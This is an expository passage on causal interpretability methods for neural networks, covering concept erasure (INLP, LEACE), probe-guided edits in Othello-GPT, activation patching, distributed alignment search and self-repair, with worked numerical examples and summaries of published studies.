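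| Deleted property | Probe accuracy before deletion (%) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion (%) | Word accuracy after random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
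| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of information that can be decoded but is not used. A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label, yet deleting this information does not harm word prediction. BERT may still use it in earlier layers.

Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from deletion was 0.085 (p = 0.87). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with six properties even a fairly strong correlation could fail to be statistically significant. The comparison is also uneven, since INLP deleted 22 directions for one property and 738 of BERT's 768 for another.

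Some of the damage was what one would expect from losing part-of-speech information. When BERT had to guess hidden words, deleting the 12-class version reduced its accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT also replaced grammatical words with content words, predicting "rotate" instead of "and", "say" instead of "of", and "final" instead of "a".

Elazar and colleagues also deleted properties from earlier layers. With the words visible, probes could identify a word's part of speech, out of 12 classes, with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but deletion did the most damage at layer 11. After a deletion in any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers could recover most of the deleted information. So when a deletion has no effect, the reason may be that later layers rebuilt what was missing.

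Deleting so many directions was a serious weakness of the experiment. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated it for the first three properties in the table. For grammatical relations and the 45-class part of speech, random deletion did more damage than INLP. Word accuracy for the 45 classes was 14.6% after INLP and 4.9% after random deletion, so the experiment no longer showed that BERT uses the property.

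### Erasing a property in one step

Mean projection doesn't require training probes. For two classes, it deletes the direction that runs from one class's average activation to the other's. In the example, the singular fragments average (1.25, 1.0) and the plural ones (0, 0.75), so the difference is (1.25, 0.25), which points in the same direction as (5, 1). After deletion (last column of the table), both classes average (−0.14, 0.72).

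A linear probe trained on these activations learns nothing. Because the averages are equal, the updates to w from the singular and plural fragments cancel, and w stays at its starting value of (0, 0).

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that this holds in general. If every class has the same average activation, no linear predictor can achieve a lower cross-entropy, or a lower value of any other convex loss, than a constant guess. The converse is also true, and both conditions are equivalent to every coordinate of the activation having zero covariance with the label. Their method, LEACE, achieves this with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations:

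h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W "whitens" the activations, rescaling them so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. P picks out the part that covaries with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. *MidSteer*, a paper on controlling generative models, shows that simply subtracting a concept's direction is the special case of LEACE (2026) in which the activations are already centred and whitened.

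LEACE deletes far less than INLP. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360. Using the gentler methods, mean projection and LEACE, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that BERT uses all three properties they tested. When they erased the 45 parts of speech, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 65.4% with mean projection and to 71.0% with LEACE, while deleting 45 random directions barely changed it. The original conclusion about parts of speech still holds, but accuracy falls by 23 to 29 percentage points instead of 82. These figures come from a single run.

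The guarantee that a property can't be recovered applies only to linear probes. In the last column of the table, the singular fragments have second coordinates of 0.67 and 0.77, and the plural ones have 0.38 and 1.06. A nonlinear probe could label all four correctly by checking whether the value is near the middle. The later layers of a network are also nonlinear, so they might do the same. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no method can hide a property from every nonlinear function without damaging other information, unless it uses detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

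Even linear scores can remain informative by some measures. A cutoff at 0.5 gets three of the four fragments right, although no linear probe can beat a constant guess on cross-entropy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that AUROC can also stay above chance when the averages are equal. It also distinguishes erasure across a whole dataset from erasure within each group. For instance, if a plural subject shifts activations one way in questions and the opposite way in statements, the shifts can cancel in the overall average. LEACE would then have nothing to delete, but anyone who knew the sentence type could still read the subject's number from the activations.

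Belrose and colleagues also used LEACE to erase part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random deletion left it at 0.69. An earlier erasure method, SAL, raised the loss to 3.24, so the choice of method can greatly change how important a property appears.

LEACE probably also disrupted more than it was meant to. In the largest Pythia model, it raised the loss to 3.20, worse than the 2.66 one would get from word frequencies alone. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should do better than that.

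### Damage to other information

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, showed that amnesic probing can wrongly indicate that a network uses a property. In their illustration, one coordinate of the activation encodes gender and the other encodes profession, and a classifier predicts profession from the profession coordinate alone. If gender and profession are correlated in the data, a probe for gender may put some weight on the profession coordinate too. They proved that this can happen even when the gender coordinate alone would give the probe perfect accuracy, because the extra weight can widen the gap between the two classes.

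Suppose the probe learns the direction (2, 1) instead of (1, 0). Deleting that direction moves an activation of (3, 1) to (0.2, −0.4). This reverses the sign of the profession coordinate, so the classifier's answer changes even though the classifier never used gender.

Kumar and colleagues confirmed this with classifiers trained not to use a given concept. One classifier predicted whether two sentences contradict each other, and was trained not to use the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never". Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data given to INLP, deleting the concept eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing. A researcher using amnesic probing would have concluded that the classifier relied on negation.

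Neither of Elazar and colleagues' controls reliably detects this error. Removing random directions will seldom remove the correlated feature. Restoring the labels is also inconclusive, because they carry information about whatever correlates with them, and the retrained prediction step can use it. Retraining also adds predictive ability. For the 12-class part of speech, accuracy with the labels restored was 97.3%, above the original 94.1%.

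LEACE has the same difficulty with correlated features. If the surgeons in a dataset are mostly men, the average profession coordinate will differ between men and women, and LEACE must remove that difference to meet its guarantee. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* discusses a variant called SPLINCE, which meets the guarantee while preserving the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label. This helps when researchers know which correlated information they need to protect.

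*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measured both kinds of failure. The researchers edited the number of the subject (singular or plural) in BERT's activations for sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb hidden. They then checked the result with separate probes not used in the edits. Completeness measures how close these probes' output is to what the edit should produce, which for a deletion is equal odds of singular and plural. Selectivity measures how little the output changes for another property, the number of the noun nearest the verb. This differs from Hewitt and Liang's use of the term. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness (C) and selectivity (S), 2CS/(C + S).

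| Method | Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | deletes the directions of successive probes | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | deletes a small subspace found by optimisation | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | moves the activation to the other side of INLP's probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

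These results are for the last layer. AlterRep was the most reliable method in layers 10 to 12, but methods based on nonlinear probes did better in layers 1 to 9.

AlterRep and INLP used the same probes, so the difference between them comes from what they do with the directions. AlterRep turns a singular subject into a plural one, like changing "boy" to "boys". INLP tries to produce a subject that is neither singular nor plural, and no English noun is like that. The checking probes weren't trained on such activations, which may explain some of INLP's low completeness. The network's later layers have the same problem, because the edited activation is outside the distribution they normally receive. Selectivity may also be overestimated, since it covers only one other property.

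Reversing a property also tests a more specific prediction than deleting it. If BERT uses the subject's number, deleting that information should leave the two verb forms about equally likely, while reversing it should make the wrong form more likely. When AlterRep reversed it, BERT's accuracy fell from 98.6% to nearly zero in most settings.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) later applied the same scores to Llama 3 8B and Pythia-70M, and its new method for replacing one value with another achieved perfect completeness and the highest reliability on most of the tests. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied how language models answer multiple-choice questions. Their probes could identify the winning option soon after the model had processed the last option, but could identify the letter to output only later. To test whether the model first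 chooses an option and then finds its letter, they replaced only the component of an activation along the probe's direction with its value from another run. The results supported this two-stage account.

### The network that learned Othello

The best-known example of testing a probe by editing activations uses the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the discs' current colours, which can change many times during a game.

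In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games of Othello. Its only input was lists of moves such as "E6", with no board and no rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when they removed every game that began with one particular opening from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

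Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4%, not much better than their 26.7% on a network with random weights. A probe with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%. On the random network it never got below 25%, so its greater capacity alone could not explain its success. They concluded that the trained network represents the board nonlinearly.

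To test whether the network uses this board, they adjusted its activations by gradient descent until the probe reported a board B′ with one square changed:

h′ = h − α ∂L(p(h), B′)/∂h

where p(h) is the probe's output, L is its cross-entropy loss for the new board, and α sets the size of each step. They edited only the last position in the sequence, but did so at several successive layers, because each layer can bring in unedited information from earlier positions. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) notes that editing a single layer also had some effect.

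If the edited board has N legal moves, the network's N most probable moves should match them. Counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed, the network averaged 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents the board linearly after all. It encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. Linear probes for these labels reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for black and white.

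Converting "mine" and "yours" into black and white takes a multiplication. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. A disc is black exactly when m × t = +1. Linear probes miss such products, as they did in Lee and Kondor's tests, but a probe with a hidden layer can learn them. The nonlinear probe had therefore done part of the computation itself, by converting the network's "mine" and "yours" into the researchers' "black" and "white".

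The successful edits had not revealed this mistake. Within a single run it is always the same player's turn, so changing a disc from black to white also changes it from "mine" to "yours" or the reverse, and both descriptions predict the same new moves. The edits showed that the network uses the information, but finding the correct description of it required comparing probes across turns.

With the right labels, editing is also much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction at each layer, which reduced the errors to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner and 0.02 when they emptied a square. Deletion has a natural meaning here because the network represents "empty" as a state in ordinary games.

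More recent work mostly supports these findings. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the game and concluded that all of them learned the board layout. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) found that the directions for different squares share structure, and used edits to test whether that structure affects the network's moves.

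*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) calculated how much of the board one could predict from where discs had been placed, without working out which ones had been captured and changed colour. The linear probe for black and white did worse than this baseline, so its accuracy of about 75% is no evidence that the network tracks captures. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy.

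An edit can succeed without using exactly the direction that the network reads. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on several variants of Othello and edited their representation of the board in one variant using a probe trained on another. These edits worked nearly as well as those made with the matching probe, even when the two probes' directions were only moderately similar.

It is also unclear how much the network depends on the board late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board. This differs from the usual account, which *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises, in which the network first updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may have a simpler method for positions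 with few empty squares. Edits to the board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network evidently uses the board there, but it may be able to find many of the same moves without it.

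## Swapping activations between runs

Activation patching replaces an activation with one that the same network computed for a different input. The replacement carries a real value of the property being studied, unlike an activation with that property deleted. The researcher doesn't need a probe to construct the replacement. Some papers call the method causal tracing or interchange intervention.

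### The procedure and the score

The method needs two prompts that lead to different outputs and otherwise differ as little as possible. Suppose the "clean" prompt is "The man with the children", which calls for "is", and the "corrupted" prompt is "The men with the children", which calls for "are". The procedure, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe it in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, takes three runs:

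1. Run the network on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved value from the clean run, and let the later layers continue from there.

If each run's output is the logit for "is" minus the logit for "are", the normalised score is

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

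A score of 0 means the swap changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean output. Suppose the difference is 4.6 in the clean run (99% for "is") and −3.0 in the corrupted run (5% for "is"). The table gives invented results for a 12-layer network.

| Residual stream copied from the clean run | Logit difference after the swap | Score |
|---|---|---|
| At "men", before layer 1 | 4.6 | 1.00 |
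| At "men", after layer 6 | 3.9 | 0.91 |
| At "men", after layer 10 | −2.6 | 0.05 |
| At "children", after layer 6 | −2.7 | 0.04 |
| At "children", after layer 10 | 4.3 | 0.96 |
| At "children", after layer 12 | 4.6 | 1.00 |

The first and last rows would come out this way in any network. The prompts differ only in the second word, so a swap there before layer 1 simply turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one. After layer 12, the network computes its logits from the vector at "children" and nothing else. The middle rows are the informative ones, since they show that the subject's number moves from the second word to the last between layers 6 and 10. The researcher would next swap the outputs of single attention heads in those layers to find the ones that move it. (Each attention module contains several heads, which work in parallel.)

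Scores can fall below 0 or above 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a swap can push the network the wrong way or overshoot the clean output.

A swap can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Activations from "The Louvre is in" would help locate where a model handles the landmark, while activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would help locate where it stores the language. Neither swap would find components that work the same way for both of its prompts, such as any that prepare the network to produce a verb, however important they are.

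### Sufficient or necessary

Copying clean activations into the corrupted run is called denoising. In the reverse, noising, researchers copy corrupted activations into the clean run and check whether the right answer disappears. The two can give opposite results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with logic gates.

Suppose components A and B both feed into C, and C produces the right answer when its value is 1. A and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

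| Run | A | B | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Noising A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Denoising tests whether a clean A is sufficient to restore the answer. It is sufficient with the OR gate but not with the AND gate, because B is still corrupted. Noising tests whether a clean A is necessary to keep the answer. It is necessary with the AND gate but not with the OR gate, where a clean B is enough. C depends on A in both circuits, but each test detects this in only one of them. A researcher who has tried only one direction therefore can't conclude that a component is unused.

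Transformers contain both kinds of structure. Attention heads that depend on earlier heads behave like AND gates, and redundant heads behave like OR gates.

A component that restores the output when denoised may be only the last stage of a computation that happened elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", because its saved value was computed from the clean words and the clean head's output. Denoising the head alone has no effect, whereas noising the head, the neuron or either word vector disrupts the completion.

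### How to corrupt the prompt

In 2022, Meng and colleagues added random noise to the vectors of the subject's words in each prompt. They then restored the outputs of several neighbouring MLP layers at a time, which had the most effect in the early and middle layers, at the subject's last word. They concluded that these layers retrieve facts.

Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of matched prompts, in which one subject replaces another of the same kind, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but a much weaker one with matched prompts. Across the settings they tried, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

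They suspect that noise disrupts the network's mechanisms as well as removing information. Their evidence comes from a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Wang and colleagues had traced the answer, "Mary", to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Early heads detect that "John" occurs twice, "S-inhibition" heads steer attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the other name to the output. On clean prompts, the name movers give "Mary" 58% of their attention on average. With noise, they give "Mary" 26% and "John" 21%. With matched prompts, they attend to the wrong name as strongly as they normally attend to the right one. Restoring the S-inhibition heads gives a score of 1.04 with matched prompts but only 0.49 with noise.

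This is good evidence that noise puts the network in an abnormal state, although Zhang and Nanda call it tentative. They don't conclude that noise always exaggerates the peak, since matched prompts gave a sharper one on some arithmetic tasks.

The results also depend on which words the researcher changes. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", patching detected at most one of the three name movers. When they instead changed the two names at the start of the sentence, almost every version of the method detected all three.

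### How to measure the effect

The same swap can look important by one metric and negligible by another. Probability is a poor metric because the size of a change in it depends heavily on the starting probability. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. The circuit for names has two such heads. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which for a harmful head meant lowering the probability of the right name by about 0.027. But that probability was only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so a head had to remove nearly all of it to be detected. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022 and was missed. The logit difference, which has no lower bound, detected both.

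In the experiment on facts, the choice of metric changed which of the subject's words appeared to have the larger effect. With noise, the effect at the subject's last word was 1.74 times that at its middle words when measured by probability, but 0.77 times when measured by logit difference.

Both papers prefer the logit difference, but it can rise even when a swap restores nothing. Suppose a swap in the example above damages the network so badly that "is" and "are" become equally likely. The logit difference rises from −3.0 to 0, for a score of 3.0/7.6, or 0.39. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the logit or log-probability of each answer separately.

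### Swapping part of an activation

A whole activation carries much more than one property. To transfer only the part that a linear probe reads, one can replace the component along the probe's weights w:

h′ = h + ((w · h_clean − w · h) / (w · w)) w

Suppose a probe for subject number is w = (2, −1). The activation for "The dogs near the gate" is h = (−0.5, 1.0), which scores −2, and the clean activation, from "The key to the cabinets", is (1.5, 1.0), which scores 2. The edit adds 4/5 of w to h, giving (1.1, 0.2). This raises the score to 2, matching the clean activation, and leaves the component perpendicular to w unchanged.

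In a study of multiple-choice questions, Wong and colleagues compared this kind of swap with swapping the whole vector. The probe was trained to identify the correct option from the activation at the line break after it. They corrupted the prompts by exchanging either the letters or the texts of two options, and copied each activation to the option with the same text or to the one with the same letter. Their "faithfulness" score is the normalised score above, calculated from the logit of the clean answer.

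| Exchanged in the corrupted prompt | Copied to the option with the same | Llama 3.2 3B, probe's direction | Llama 3.2 3B, whole vector | Qwen3 8B, probe's direction | Qwen3 8B, whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | text | −0.01 | 1.02 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Letters | letter | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Texts | text | −0.28 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Texts | letter | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.91 |

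In one of the eight comparisons, the single direction restored far more of the answer than the whole vector, 0.75 against 0.18. Wong and colleagues suggest that the whole vector also carried information about a different option's text, which clashed with the surrounding prompt, while swapping only the single direction left most of the context intact. That seems plausible for Llama, but the whole vector did very well in the same test on Qwen. More generally, the table shows that the probe's direction carried a signal tied to the letter, since it had almost no useful effect when the researchers matched options by text.

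They also swapped the directions their probe used to identify the winning option. The swap had a negligible effect right after the last option, even though the probe was already accurate there. The effect became large only at the opening bracket just before the answer, where the score rose above 1. So the network doesn't appear to choose its letter directly from those directions at the earlier position, though it may use information there that is spread over more dimensions than the swap covered.

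### Learning which part to swap

A probe learns the directions that best predict labels. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm that the network follows. It then looks for directions along which swapping activations between runs changes the output as the hypothesis predicts.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, with an example small enough to check by hand. A network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It has two hidden units,

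h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. The hypothesis is that the network stores the two inputs separately and then combines them.

If h₁ stores the first input, copying h₁ from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) should change the answer to "true". The copied h₁ is 0.60 and the existing h₂ is 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the answer stays "false" and the hypothesis seems to fail.

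But the hidden units are just the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating them back gives new coordinates,

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂
y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂

which equal the two inputs. Copying y₁ from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) gives y = (1, 1), or h = (0.60, 1.28) in the original coordinates. The sum is now 1.88 and the answer is "true", as the hypothesis predicts. The network does store the inputs separately, but not in separate units.

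In a real network nobody knows the right rotation, so DAS learns it. If R is the rotation, and D is a matrix that keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero, the swapped activation is

h′ = R⁻¹[(I − D)R h_base + D R h_source]

where I is the identity matrix, "base" is the run that receives the swap and "source" is the run that supplies it. For each pair of inputs, the hypothesised algorithm determines what the answer should be if one of its variables took the value it has in the source run. Gradient descent then adjusts R until the swaps produce those answers, while the network's own weights stay frozen. The measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps that lead to the predicted answer. In the original method, researchers have to choose how many coordinates to swap. A later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this too.

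Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. They hypothesized that the network first works out whether each pair is equal and then compares the two results. In the first layer, the best rotation predicted the effect of essentially every swap. Searching through groups of individual neurons gave at most 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

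They then checked whether they had named the variable correctly. If the coordinates for "the first pair is equal" only stored the two objects, a second rotation should be able to isolate the first object within them. Its accuracy was no better than guessing, so the network seems to represent equality itself.

The same check had the opposite result for a version of BERT that judged whether one sentence implies another, where the sentences differed in a single word. DAS found coordinates that seemed to encode whether one word implies the other, as "taxi" implies "car", and swapping these coordinates always had the predicted effect. But a second rotation could isolate the identity of one of the words with 97% to 98% accuracy. The coordinates apparently stored the two words rather than the relation between them, so the swaps alone would have supported the wrong label.

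DAS can also find structure that training did not put there. Geiger and colleagues applied it to networks with random weights, which got the answer right half the time. In small networks, DAS accuracy stayed at chance. It rose above chance once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because the search had so many random mechanisms to choose from. Powerful probes have the same problem, and modern language models have very large hidden layers. A high accuracy therefore needs to be compared with results from random networks and rival algorithms. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping only some coordinates can also create activations outside the natural distribution. These may trigger pathways that ordinary inputs never use.

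### Later layers compensate

Even a swap that uses only natural activations can make an important component look unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured the importance of each layer in a 7-billion-parameter language model in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted token. The total effect is how much that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on a different prompt.

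For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since later layers also lose whatever they would have read from the missing output. When the researchers disrupted an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together offset about 70% of the loss.

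Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text from the models' training data. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. In experiments on several families of models, self-repair appeared in many later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. Replacing a helpful head's output sometimes even raised the logit.

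Some of this isn't repair in any useful sense. The normalisation before the logits divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length. A head that supports the right answer usually points in much the same direction as the rest of the vector, so removing its contribution makes the vector shorter. The network then divides by a smaller number, which scales up everything that remains. If S is the original divisor, S′ is the new one, and no later layer responds to the change, then

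change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

With an original logit of 10, a ratio of 1.02 and a lost direct effect of 0.5, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda very cautiously estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

Nobody has fully explained the rest. Wang and colleagues suggested that training with dropout makes networks able to work with parts missing, but the model McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without it. Rushing and Nanda speculate that each layer acts to reduce whatever error remains in the current prediction, so a later head can do a task that an earlier head has not done. This would fit the name movers and their backups, though some basic kinds of head don't seem to have backups.

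Self-repair mostly makes negative results less reliable. A few components usually matter far more than the others, so they still stand out even if the measured effect is only 30% of the true one. But researchers may miss borderline components, and on a narrow set of prompts self-repair can hide a component's effect completely.

### Effects that don't add up

Self-repair is one way in which a component's effect can depend on what the other components are doing. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure this dependence by combining the results of four runs:

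interaction = clean − denoised − noised + corrupted

They prove that the noising effect (clean − noised) equals the denoising effect (denoised − corrupted) plus this interaction. The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the AND gate above and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the OR gate.

Denoising and noising can give very different results in real networks. In GPT-2 small, one name mover head has an effect of 2.58 on the logit difference under denoising and 0.29 under noising. It ranks first among the model's 144 heads by denoising but twelfth by noising. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name rank in the top 26 by noising, but only one of them does by denoising. Those heads have little effect unless other parts of the circuit are also in their clean state.

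The size of the interaction depends on the prompts as well as on the network. If δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it, then for a smooth network

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

where H is the average curvature of the later computation, meaning how far it departs from a straight line. The interaction is therefore small when the prompts are nearly alike or the later layers are nearly linear. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the prompts differ in one word, the rank correlation between noising and denoising across heads was 0.996. On the task with names, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated ones. In GPT-2 medium, the latter figure was only 0.15.

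Closely matched prompts give a cleaner measurement, but they can miss parts of a circuit. If the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, it still contains a repeated name, so heads that detect repetition behave much the same in both runs. One such head has the second-largest effect under noising with three unrelated names, but falls outside the top 26 with swapped names.

Interactions matter even more when researchers swap several components at once. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 26 heads in the circuit for names, which lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, which no list of scores for individual heads would have predicted. The heads outside the circuit normally help, since replacing them alone lowers the difference by 1.44. But once the circuit is disabled, they shift the output towards the wrong name, and replacing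 them raises the difference by 1.08.

The finding that particular MLP layers store facts has a similar problem, because Meng and colleagues restored several layers together. When Zhang and Nanda restored five neighbouring layers at once, the peak effect was 1.75 times as high as when they restored the same layers one at a time and added up the effects. The layers may well work together, but the height of the peak doesn't show how much any one of them contributes.

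### The best place to edit may be elsewhere

Meng and colleagues hoped that finding where a model recalls a fact would show where to change it, so they used patching to choose which MLP layers' weights to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) and found that patching results gave essentially no guidance about which layer was best to edit. Edits could succeed in layers where patching had found little sign of the fact.

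*Weight Patching* (2026) explains that activation patching identifies where information takes effect during a run, which may be where the network only collects or passes on information from elsewhere. A weight edit succeeds if it makes the network give a new answer, and edits to many different layers can do that because every layer adds to the same residual stream. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the network stored the fact in that layer, and a failed edit doesn't refute a patching result.

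## Interventions that succeed through pathways the network does not normally use

When researchers swap only part of an activation, they combine pieces of two runs, and there may be no input for which the network would compute that combination. The later layers still respond to it, and sometimes they produce the output the researchers predicted, but through a pathway that plays no part in the network's ordinary behaviour. The experiment then supports a false claim about what the network normally uses.

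### A swap that works for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden units. The network takes a number x, computes

h = (x, 0, x)

and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. The third unit carries the number from the input to the output. The first unit also contains x, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second unit could affect the output, but it is zero for every input.

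Suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and replaces the component along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 with its value from a run on x′ = 5. The two activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and their dot products with v are 0.71 and 3.54. The swap adds the difference, 2.83, times v to the first activation. This adds (2, 2, 0) and gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. In general, the swap produces ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), and the output is x′.

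| Direction swapped | Activation after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

A swap changes the output only if the two runs differ along the chosen direction and the later computation responds to changes along it. The runs differ in h₁, which is disconnected from the output, while h₂ affects the output but is dormant, meaning that it doesn't vary between ordinary inputs. Swapping along the direction h₁ + h₂ takes the difference in h₁ and writes half of it into h₂, which changes the output. DAS evaluates a direction only by the outputs it produces, so its objective doesn't favor h₃ over the combined direction.

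### The same effect in GPT-2

An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden neurons, and an output matrix turns their activations into the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. The matrix therefore has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions. Changing the activations along any direction in this space has no effect on the layer's output, so every such direction is disconnected in the same sense as h₁.

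Makelov and colleagues looked for a dormant pathway in GPT-2 on the task of choosing between two names. The model relies on information about which name came first. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 write this to the residual stream, and the name movers in later layers read it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them, but earlier work had found that it contributes very little.

They used DAS to find one direction in that MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream just after it, then swapped the values along each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The table shows how much the swaps reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. A 100% reduction makes the two names equally likely, and a larger reduction makes the wrong name more likely than the right one.

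| Swapped | Reduction in logit difference | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
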